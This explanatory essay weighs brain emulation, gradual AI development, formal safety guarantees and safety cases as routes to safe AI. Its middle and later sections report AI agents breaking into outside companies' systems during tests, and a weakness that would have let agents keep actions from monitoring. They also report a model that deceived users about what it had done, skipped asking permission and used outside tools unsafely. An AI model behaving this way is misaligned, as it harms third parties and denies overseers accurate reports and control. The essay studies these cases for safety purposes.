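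One forum contributor later argued that speeding up emulation would still reduce the risk from AI. Emulated people could check an AI's decisions far more cheaply and quickly than biological people can. People would have less reason to build AI if emulations could do much of the same work, and a society with emulations would already have learned to police its computers. A reader replied that emulation was so unlikely to arrive before AI that funding it would mainly speed up AI. Another worried more about cruelty, since a sadist could make many copies of a suffering mind.

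The fullest case against brain emulation research appeared in a more recent forum essay. Its author thought a true emulation would be at least mostly aligned with human values and might save humanity from other AIs. But researchers would first have to learn to emulate parts of the brain, and AI companies could use those parts without copying the motives that make a whole person trustworthy. The author therefore concluded that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would do harm.

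Suppose a project has a 5% chance of producing a complete emulation, and failure would add one percentage point to the risk of extinction. To make the project worthwhile, success would have to lower the risk by more than 19 points, because 0.05 × 19 equals 0.95 × 1. With a 1% chance of success, success would have to lower the risk by more than 99 points, which is hardly possible.

The author considered several ways to avoid the problem. Researchers could use machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge of the brain, but the result might behave like a human for thirty seconds and then gradually diverge as it learned in inhuman ways. A single secret project would probably leak. Copying a brain without understanding any part of it is conceivable, but the author thought nobody could do it in practice.

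The essay is weakest on the size of the harm. It reports an impression that little knowledge had passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and attributes this to the limited progress of brain emulation. That may be right, but it means the danger is still a prediction. The essay also concedes that mapping the brain's wiring without explaining how it learns might do more good than harm. Donors worried about partial emulations could therefore fund scanning but not models of learning, although a working emulation would eventually need both.

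### The state of emulation in 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which behaves like the original because it has the same internal causes, from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. A chatbot trained on somebody's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up, while an emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. The difference matters for friendliness because the argument for uploads depends on copying a person's motives, and a simulation might copy only how the person talks.

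Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals. The largest human sample mapped in this detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first map of a worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace.

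A map of which neurons connect is also not enough for emulation, because it doesn't show everything about how they behave. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see each cell fire.

In *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026), Google researchers Januszewski and Jain described the largest brain map so far. It covers the central nervous system of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons, and took a decade of collaboration. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons, and Januszewski and Jain wrote that modelling it "remains out of reach".

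Emulation attracted wide attention in March 2026, when the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans itself and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), described a more limited system. The brain model contains about 140,000 neurons, but the walking comes from separate controllers trained to imitate real flies. In a real fly, more than 1,000 neurons carry commands from the brain to the body. Only a few of these control the virtual body, and the engineers chose by hand how strongly each should affect its movements. What the virtual fly sees has little influence on what it does, and hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing.

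According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, the brain model takes its wiring and number of contacts from a real fly, but it uses the same firing threshold for every neuron because nobody can measure the thresholds separately. When researchers tested the model's predictions by activating particular cells in live flies, some predictions were right and others were wrong. This is progress in neuroscience, but a fly that hardly learns can't show whether an uploaded person would keep their values for centuries.

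Larger models rely on more guesswork. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* described a simulation of nearly ten million neurons in a mouse's cortex, the brain's outer layer. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors in 2024. They ran about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of natural speed and had to guess the connections between neurons from an MRI scan. Running even that crude model at a thousand times natural speed, as Salamon imagined, would require a computer 120,000 times as fast.

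The Asimov Press essay predicts that the first human brain emulation will arrive "likely in the next few decades". Its author once thought the idea absurd, but after a year of research believed that new methods could map an entire mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. A 2023 estimate had put the cost of human checking alone at $7 billion or more. The author had taken up the subject mainly to reduce the risks of AI, but became less certain that emulation would help because AI was developing so fast.

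Others hope to model a human brain without mapping it neuron by neuron. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* reported a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, though questions remained about whether it would be feasible or useful. A model trained to predict a brain's responses could be valuable for medicine. But unless it also reproduced the causes of those responses, it would be a simulation, and the 2010 essay's argument for trusting uploads would not apply to it.

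### Goertzel's plan to learn from early systems

Goertzel's alternative was to learn about AI ethics by building AIs. In the 2010 essay published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, he proposed starting with early systems such as artificial toddlers, helpers for scientists, video game characters and robot butlers. Researchers would study these systems' ethical and intellectual behavior and use the results to develop a solid theory. Humanity would then decide together what to do next, such as building a superhuman AI, pausing because of the risks, or creating a Nanny AI.

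The plan depends on the early systems being safe enough to study. Goertzel thought they would be, because he considered a hard takeoff very unlikely until an AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress towards that level to be fairly gradual. He worried more that people might use an early system for destructive purposes, or rush to turn it into a superhuman AI that then did harm of its own accord.

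The last step of Goertzel's plan is hard to reconcile with the end of the same essay, where he wrote that the human race "is not going to voluntarily halt technological progress". If he was right, humanity wouldn't choose the pause that his plan offers, however alarming the experiments turned out to be. The plan would still produce knowledge that developers could use to make later systems safer, but it would lose much of its appeal, which was that people would make an informed choice before the dangerous step.

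### What have language models shown?

Companies have since carried out the first part of the plan with language models, AIs that learn mainly from large amounts of text. These systems have become more capable over several years, and developers could study each generation before building the next. None of the early systems suddenly took over the world. This supports Goertzel's view that people can build and examine early systems without an immediate hard takeoff, although Yudkowsky's prediction concerned more capable systems.

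Studying them has caused some harm. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills when the agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated were exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April.

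Goertzel could fairly claim that his plan had worked in one respect, since the incidents taught people something important about AI agents while they could still be stopped. OpenAI moved to contain its agents and paused part of its training for two weeks, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a later model, which had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests.

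But the plan assumes that researchers can keep the experiment under control, and in this case the experiment caused the harm. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. With a solid theory of AI ethics, the third step in Goertzel's plan, OpenAI should have been able to foresee that its agents might behave this way. Nothing like a collective decision followed. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run at the end of August, and other companies made their own choices about theirs.

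The July attack is also a reason to be cautious about the argument from a thousand uploads. More than half of a large group of agents joined in, so having many agents was no protection. They had presumably learned much the same habits from similar training. A thousand copies of one upload might behave much more like those agents than uploads of a thousand different people would, because different people have more varied faults.

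Everything learned so far comes from systems that people could stop. Gillen's objection about testing a ship only on a lake applies here too, because an AI that no one can stop may face temptations that present systems never have. The record is therefore much better evidence about the next generation of models than about a superintelligence. It does give developers a list of actual faults to investigate, which neither of the other routes provides.

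By late 2026, donors faced a different choice than in 2010. Companies were already developing AI gradually, whether or not anyone thought it the safest route, and human brain emulation was still decades away, even on an optimistic forecast. Research on emulation could matter if AI development stalled or governments agreed to a very long pause. Otherwise, the commenters who said in 2010 that engineered AI would come first were probably right, and extra effort will do more good in finding faults early and making sure companies act on them. The table compares the two routes with designed friendly AI. It includes the chance of finishing in time because a fair comparison has to account for it.

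| Route | What must go right | What evidence exists | Can people correct errors? | Can it arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain emulation | The copy keeps the original person's motives, society controls copying and editing, and emulations then handle designed AI well | Long experience of humans, but none of uploads; fly models that largely lack learning | At first, by restarting a saved copy or relying on other uploads; much less easily once a dangerous group can copy itself freely | Probably not, unless designed AI stalls or governments delay it for decades |
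| Gradual AI development | Tests reveal faults while people can still stop the system, and developers act on what they find | Years of experience with language models, including the break-ins of July 2026 | So far, though sometimes only after harm; nobody knows whether this will hold for superhuman AI | It is already under way |
| Designed friendly AI | Researchers specify the right goal, show that the AI will keep it, and finish before less careful teams | Partial results about simplified self-modifying agents; no working system | On paper before launch; probably not after a hard takeoff | Unlikely without a long delay to other AI, since the theory is incomplete |

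## Can formal guarantees be had for today's AI?

Companies that develop AI in gradual steps rely on tests to find its faults, and tests can miss some. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) noted in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that ChatGPT's developers had evaluated it for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. The group, which includes the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, wants developers of dangerous systems to provide quantitative safety guarantees, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants must. The demand for proof therefore had new advocates by the time Yudkowsky and Soares disowned it in 2025.

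### Programs that carry their own proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro had made a more ambitious proposal in 2023, based on the fact that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so a search can take years, but a checker only has to read the finished proof once. The checker for MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics, is 300 lines of Python. People can therefore let an AI they don't trust search for a proof, then check it with a small program they do trust.

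Proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s, applies this idea to software. It works as follows:

1. The owner of a computer publishes a specification, such as that no program may read memory outside its own area.
2. A supplier writes a program and finds a proof that it meets the specification.
3. The supplier sends the program and the proof together.
4. The computer checks that the proof is valid and is about this exact program. It runs the program only if the check succeeds.

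The owner does not have to trust the supplier or understand the program.

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to extend this to hardware, with chips that run code only if it comes with a proof. They considered a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. In their plan, the design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating.

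They expected neural networks to do the learning and another AI to rewrite what the networks had learned as ordinary code. The proofs would accompany that code, because the networks' inner workings are too messy to verify. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a toy example. An automated tool analysed a network that had learned to add and wrote a Python program that used the same method. Researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. Addition has an exact definition, but nobody has one for what a chatbot learns about medicine or law, so it is unclear what anyone would prove about the extracted program.

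### Is proof the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro used Gödel's completeness theorem to support their claim that proof is the only path to guaranteed control. The theorem implies that if a statement is true in every situation a set of axioms allows, it can be proved from those axioms. They reasoned that, because computers have a finite number of states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it.

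This works for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely, though the proof might be too long for anyone to find. It doesn't work when the machine operates in a world we only partly understand, because the axioms may allow situations that never occur. For example, if the axioms don't settle whether a certain molecule is toxic, nobody can prove from them that it is harmless, but if it is harmless, an attacker still can't use it to poison anyone.

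Their better argument is that an intelligent adversary can fake evidence that a system is safe but cannot make a correct checker accept an invalid proof. This is a strong reason to prefer proofs to tests where proofs are available, but it is no reason to think they are available everywhere.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a family of approaches that each have three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

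One of their examples is screening DNA orders. A DNA synthesis machine builds strands from a sequence of letters a customer sends. Researchers need these machines for medicine, but someone could use one to make a pathogen.

Suppose the only specification is that the machine must never build a strand containing any 200-letter stretch from a fixed list of known pathogens. The world model can then be little more than a description of the machine, including the fact that the strand it builds matches the letters it receives. The verifier has to prove that the screening program compares every stretch with the list, and that synthesis cannot start until the comparison is finished. Testing every case is impossible, since there are 4^200, or about 10^120, possible stretches. A proof covers them all because it is based on the program's steps and doesn't require trying each stretch. Dalrymple and colleagues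 count a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier early targets.

However, a customer could order two shorter pieces and join them, or order a new pathogen that isn't on the list. The fuller version of the example therefore requires the risk of harmful applications to stay below a conservative bound for every sequence. The specification must then define harm, and the world model must relate molecules to disease. Verification can be just as rigorous as before, but its conclusion depends on much less certain premises.

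Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels.

| Part | Near the bottom | In between | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | Level 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Level 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked | Level 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
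| Specification (0–7) | Level 1: human judges use their intuition | Level 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | Level 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | Level 1: improvised tests | Level 6: an estimate that would become correct with unlimited computation | Level 10: a sound bound, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The machine with a fixed list could combine a Level 3 specification with a Level 9 verifier. At Level 9, the verifier gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, which means the true probability is no higher than the bound if the world model is right. The bound need not be zero, so a machine with a one-in-a-million chance of making a pathogen could count as "guaranteed safe" if society had accepted that risk.

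The world model may also be wrong, and small chances of error add up over many steps, as they do when an AI repeatedly modifies itself. If the chance of an error in the model is at most one in a million at each step, a plan proved safe for 10,000 steps has at least a 99% chance of being safe, but over a million steps that minimum falls to about 37%. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying an AI for a limited time, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This makes each proof easier, but it reduces the total risk from a faulty world model only if people also use the interruptions to find and correct the faults.

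### Bengio's probabilistic bounds

Bengio's approach, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, avoids choosing a single world model. It considers many theories and gives each theory T a probability according to the data D. The overall probability of harm is then

P(harm | D) = the sum, over all theories T, of P(harm | T) × P(T | D)

Suppose biologists have three theories about a new DNA sequence. The first has a 90% probability and implies a 0.01% chance of harm. The second has a 9% probability and implies a 1% chance, and the third has a 1% probability and implies a 50% chance. The overall chance of harm is

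0.90 × 0.01% + 0.09 × 1% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 0.6%

Most of this comes from the least likely theory. A machine with a limit of 0.1% would refuse the order, but one that used only the most likely theory would accept it.

Real problems have too many theories to list, so Bengio proposes training a neural network to sample theories roughly in proportion to their probability. With more computation, the samples should get closer to the correct distribution. But an assurance that an estimate would eventually become correct does not establish how wrong it is today. Dalrymple and colleagues put this kind of assurance at Level 6 on the verifier scale, and say that strong guarantees need at least Level 8. The estimate can also be badly wrong if none of the theories includes the way the sequence would actually cause harm.

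People may be unable to assign probabilities to some uncertainties. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could then contain a set of possibilities, such as different ways a person might behave, and that the specification should have to hold for every one. In the DNA example, the machine would have to treat the chance of harm as 50%, which would make it safer but lead it to refuse many more orders.

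### Dickson's objection

Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that people can prove things about symbols but not about the physical world, and that models of the world give estimates rather than guarantees. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, calls his essay one of the two most substantive critiques.

His example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that certain onboard software had no design errors. They did not prove that the rover would land, or even that the program would keep running despite a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

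Dickson thought the dangers people most fear from AI were much harder to model than a landing. To predict precisely what a new virus would do to people, he argued, scientists would have to simulate it and a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect model, scientists would need detailed data about the body's initial state. He added that a proof that drones cannot crash would already be worth a fortune, so examples should be easy to find if such proofs were remotely practical.

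Zac Hatfield-Dodds made the same point about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that the DNA proposal asked for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Dickson was less fair about what his opponents had promised. He wrote that most of them believed they could guarantee failure rates of 0% for complex AI systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe objected that the approach does not depend on a 0% failure rate and that the specification may include probabilities of harm. This objection is right about Dalrymple and colleagues, but Dickson's description better fits Tegmark and Omohundro, who wrote of AIs that provably never lie, escape or invent bioweapons.

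### How the defenders answered

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* grants that any guarantee is about a model, but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is accurate whether the temperature is 20 or 45. A model like this, which allows for everything the real system might do and perhaps more, is called a sound overapproximation. Anything proved safe in such a model is safe in reality too. The model also needs less data, because it doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen.

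Sound models are easy to make if they don't have to be useful. A DNA synthesis machine could assume that every sequence is dangerous unless experts have established that it is harmless. If they could vouch for 200 of every 1,000 orders, and one of the other 800 were dangerous, the machine would refuse 800 orders to block that one, and laboratories probably wouldn't buy it. A critic in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind were feasible. Another critic asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, which is needed to prove that an AI cannot manipulate people. That seems the hardest case, because if a model allowed for every possible human reaction, almost nothing the AI could say would count as safe.

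The defenders also want a monitor to compare the model's predictions with what happens, and to switch to a simpler backup controller if they differ. This is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model being right and the monitor checks whether it is. The first critic liked the idea but thought a real guarantee would make it pointless. A monitor is most useful when a mistake shows up early and people can undo it, so it would work better for a power grid drifting out of balance than for a pathogen that has already left the laboratory.

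Omohundro replied to Dickson himself. He agreed with most of the specific points but thought that engineers could design systems so as to make them easy to verify. He also argued that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday conditions, and that one can often prove something about a system without simulating it. He gave the example of a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m, velocity v and acceleration a, and the spring has stiffness k, then at a distance x from its resting point the weight obeys

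ma = −kx

Without friction, the total energy of a weight on a spring, E = ½mv² + ½kx², never changes, because its rate of change is v(ma + kx), which is zero. Since ½mv² cannot be negative, ½kx² can never exceed E, so the weight can never be further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. With 2 joules of energy and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, it always stays within 20 centimetres of that point.

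This settles the weight's limits for all time, but only because somebody found a quantity, the energy, that makes the proof short. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a British research programme, Ammann hopes that AI can find similar quantities for much more complicated systems. A neural network would learn a "neural certificate", a mathematical object that implies the system is safe, and a small trusted program would check it. This is a promising way to verify a power grid's controller because engineers have equations for the grid, but nobody has comparable equations for how a new DNA sequence affects a person.

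Omohundro also pointed to the millions of bridges that people cross every day. Engineers have precise rules for building bridges, and an AI could prove that each new design follows them. But the rules are trustworthy because engineers learned from bridges that fell. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. A proof that an AI follows the rules would be much less reassuring if nobody had yet been able to find out whether the rules work.

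One person in the discussion distinguished between protecting a program and protecting the world from it. A programmer can prove that a program never writes past the end of its memory, whatever input an attacker sends. Proving that the same program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database would require a description of that database and of every other system the program might reach. Most of what people fear from a superhuman AI falls under this second problem, protecting the world from the program.

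### What people have verified so far

The best-known verified program is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs can do. The original version had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof that it met its specification ran to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of code. ARIA (2025), a British government research funder, cites HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, to show that formal verification can make software meaningfully more secure.

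Chip designers have routinely used automated provers since about 2000, mostly on parts of a design. In 2023, engineers reported proving that a circuit correctly divides numbers in a standard 64-bit format. The proof took 7.5 hours of computing after they had split the problem into smaller ones. Designers still rely heavily on simulation to check complete chips.

Neural networks are harder to verify. In 2017, researchers verified properties of 300-neuron networks that advise drones on how to avoid other aircraft. For example, they showed that a network would not report the way clear when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching. They could state this property exactly because the network's inputs were numbers such as distance and speed. A self-driving car's network receives images, and nobody has a formal definition of which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Later methods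 can handle larger networks, but leading language models have many billions of weights. A specification such as "never gives harmful advice" is also much vaguer than one about approaching aircraft.

Dalrymple and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty, because their verifier can check an AI's output instead of the AI itself. If a language model writes a program and a proof, the checker needs to examine only those two things, however large or opaque the model is. So formal guarantees are already possible for some of what today's AI produces. They are not possible for its behaviour in general, because much of its output is conversation and advice, which has no specification to check it against.

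### Do better theorem provers remove the bottleneck?

Finding proofs used to be the obvious obstacle to formal guarantees. In 2020, an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in MetaMath's library, and in 2022 a Meta system proved 82.6%. Dickson doubted that AI would transform formal verification in time to help. In his 2024 reply, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026.

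By May 2026, according to Ammann, AI agents could write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. In one case she cited, a model rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, work that might have taken an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. But she wrote that people's ability to verify software had not kept pace. Better AI produces better provers but also more code to verify, so the amount of unverified code can grow even as proofs get easier to produce.

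Suppose a verification project takes 100 days, with 60 for the proof, 25 for the specification and 15 for the world model. An AI that finds proofs a hundred times faster would reduce the total to about 41 days, because the specification and the world model would still take 40.

AI can help with those too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two versions disagree. Other systems translate ordinary language into formal statements. A mistake in translation is dangerous because the proof that follows may still be flawless. If an AI turns "never make a pathogen on this list" into "never make a strand identical to one on this list", a customer can get around the rule by adding a single letter. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as proofs scale up, so people will need to check those especially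 carefully.

These gains therefore matter more when people can already say exactly what they want. When an AI translates a program into another language, the new program should do the same thing as the old one, so the old program serves as most of the specification. In such cases, better provers may remove the main bottleneck. They do little to remove it in the broad DNA problem, because even a perfect prover couldn't determine which unfamiliar sequences cause disease.

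### ARIA's change of course

ARIA set up *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme, to try these ideas in practice. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the framework's first author, and is due to end in late 2027. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Ammann explains that another aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", systems that check its outputs before they take effect. In April 2025, ARIA still described the goal as developing "the safety standards we need for transformational AI".

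The programme changed direction in late 2025 because AI was advancing faster than its directors had expected. ARIA moved £18 million it had set aside for training specialised AI models into general modelling and proof tools that it expected the leading companies' models to be able to use. It then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the programme's main focus. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann succeeded him as director.

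Ammann gave a political reason as well as a technical one. He said international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA added that events had disproved its earlier assumption that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. This is also a serious problem for Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, because chips that require proofs don't restrain someone who runs an open model on other chips.

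Cybersecurity suits formal methods better than biology does, because software is already a formal object and a requirement such as "nobody gets in without a valid password" is fairly easy to state. A funding call that closed in July 2026 asked for teams to build and verify security-critical components, and for other teams to attack them. The attacks matter because they may reveal what a specification has left out. ARIA planned a rolling £10 million call for August 2026, shared with another of its programmes, Scaling Trust. ARIA reviews applications every quarter, but expects to fund only a few projects and may fund none in a given round.

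The new plan is more likely to produce something useful soon, and verified software would make it harder for an AI to escape from a test or break into a hospital's computers. But the cancelled round would have provided evidence on whether guarantees can extend from software to the physical world, the question that divided Dickson and Omohundro. Some of the first-round projects, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, may still provide a little. That project's team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry before choosing what to model, which suggests how much work comes before the first proof.

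## What do developers and regulators accept instead of proof?

Nobody has proved that any leading language model is safe, but companies keep releasing new ones, so they need another way to decide when a model is safe enough. In 2024, Anthropic wrote that a mathematical guarantee of an AI's safety in the real world was "probably infeasible" and that developers should write safety cases instead. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated use. Anthropic thought a safety case should ideally end with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, but did not say how high that limit could be.

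*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a system as "safe enough" if it does not pose unacceptable risk, so a safety case is incomplete until somebody decides how much risk to accept.

### How a safety case works

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, worked out how to apply the method, which six British industries already used, to AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. Suppose a company wants to offer a new assistant to the public for six months. It would proceed roughly as follows:

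1. The company states its claims. "The assistant will not cause a catastrophe" is too vague to check, so it makes more specific claims, such as that the assistant will not help anyone make a biological weapon.
2. It gives an argument for each claim. For example, it may argue that the assistant knows too little to be of use to a terrorist.
3. It collects evidence for each step of the argument. A red team, whose job is to find ways of causing harm, gives the assistant safe tasks that anyone making such a weapon would have to be able to do. The company also trains the assistant on people's solutions to these tasks, in case it has abilities that ordinary tests miss.
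4. It estimates the remaining risk and compares it with a limit set beforehand. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% for the whole period of use as an example.

The 0.1% limit applies to the combined risk from all the dangers. If the company estimates a 0.04% risk from each of biological weapons, a major cyberattack and the AI's escape, the total is about 0.12% and the case fails.

Clymer and colleagues compared an AI to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is a baby, if he is in jail, if he would not steal it even if he could, or if a reliable head of security says it is safe. Similarly, a developer can argue that an AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that restrictions prevent it from causing one, that it behaves well although it could do harm, or that a trustworthy AI adviser says it is safe.

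They expected developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as AI improves. An AI that could do half of all mental work, measured by economic value, would probably have some dangerous abilities, so nobody could argue that it was too weak to do harm.

A safety case comes closest to a claim of friendliness when developers argue that their AI could do harm but behaves well. They then have to show that it will still behave well in situations unlike the tests, and that it is not just waiting for an opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought this would probably require fundamental advances in research. So a safety case lets developers avoid the problem of friendliness only while their AI is too weak, or too well confined, to do great harm.

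Another difficulty is that the developer writes the safety case, and a reader may not notice a danger the developer left out. Charles Haddon-Cave raised this problem after investigating the crash of a British military aircraft, the Nimrod, and proposed "risk cases" focused on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues recommended that outside experts write a risk case for each AI, with at least as much effort as the developer puts into the safety case. Regulators would weigh both cases, and would withdraw their approval if new evidence undermined the safety case.

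Researchers who study safety in other fields are dissatisfied with how AI researchers have used the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) called on AI researchers to rethink the method's foundations.

### OpenAI's "north star"

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published its own guidelines in a post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company called safety cases "an aspirational north star". It admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of AI capability adds complexity.

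The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, and not the use of a finished model, which was Clymer and colleagues' main concern. There is good reason to start earlier, because developing and testing a model inside the company becomes riskier as models improve, as OpenAI had explained in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so during a test.

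Under the guidelines, several senior managers review the safety case before a training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* names the chief scientist, the head of safety, and either the head of the research department or a vice president, and reports that each should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the plan in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* and thought that carrying it out in full would put OpenAI "miles ahead of where we are today". He wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes too, and wanted OpenAI to count an AI's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That seems right, because a failed attempt is as much evidence of the AI's motives as a successful one. But he doubted that OpenAI's full list would make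 a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, two days after publishing the guidelines. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported that an earlier pilot review had found new weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. Readers of a safety case that relied on those fixes would have had to trust the company's claim.

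OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now has to pass one safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before the public can use it. At each stage, the company asks whether its protections are "sufficient" for what the model can do and what it has access to. The answer is still the company's judgement, though a committee of its foundation's board oversees the process.

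### How companies decide on a release

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that failing a safety test can stop a product. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. She said it was also worse at asking permission before going ahead with tasks, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

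GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved, and OpenAI's older rules might not have caught this. The *Preparedness Framework* concentrates on dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, and requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a model that has them.

However, Jain compared the model with its predecessor, and a new model can pass that comparison and still be unsafe if the old one was no better. The decision was also fairly easy to justify commercially. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. The company also hoped to train later models from the same base. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that behaved badly when it detected no monitoring.

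In the system cards for its 2026 models, Anthropic rated risk in words, calling it "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. It released Opus 5.5 despite the slightly worse rating, so it evidently accepts more than "very low" risk.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to support such judgements with a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers its models' abilities and behaviour, the protections in place, and the risk that remains. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it has to explain how the new model changes the analysis. It also promises to state whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

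Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of applying the policy, make the final decision. The February 2026 version of the policy requires outside review only for highly capable models, and only if the public report omits information readers would need to judge the overall risk. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their findings.

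These ratings would be easier to compare with a limit if Anthropic attached probabilities to them. "Low" could mean one in a hundred to one reader and one in a million to another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. His estimate is consistent with a rating of "low" because it covers AI in general, while the rating covers one present model. But each model in a long series could be correctly rated "low" while the danger from the whole industry kept rising.

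### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, contained a test that did not depend on what its competitors did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

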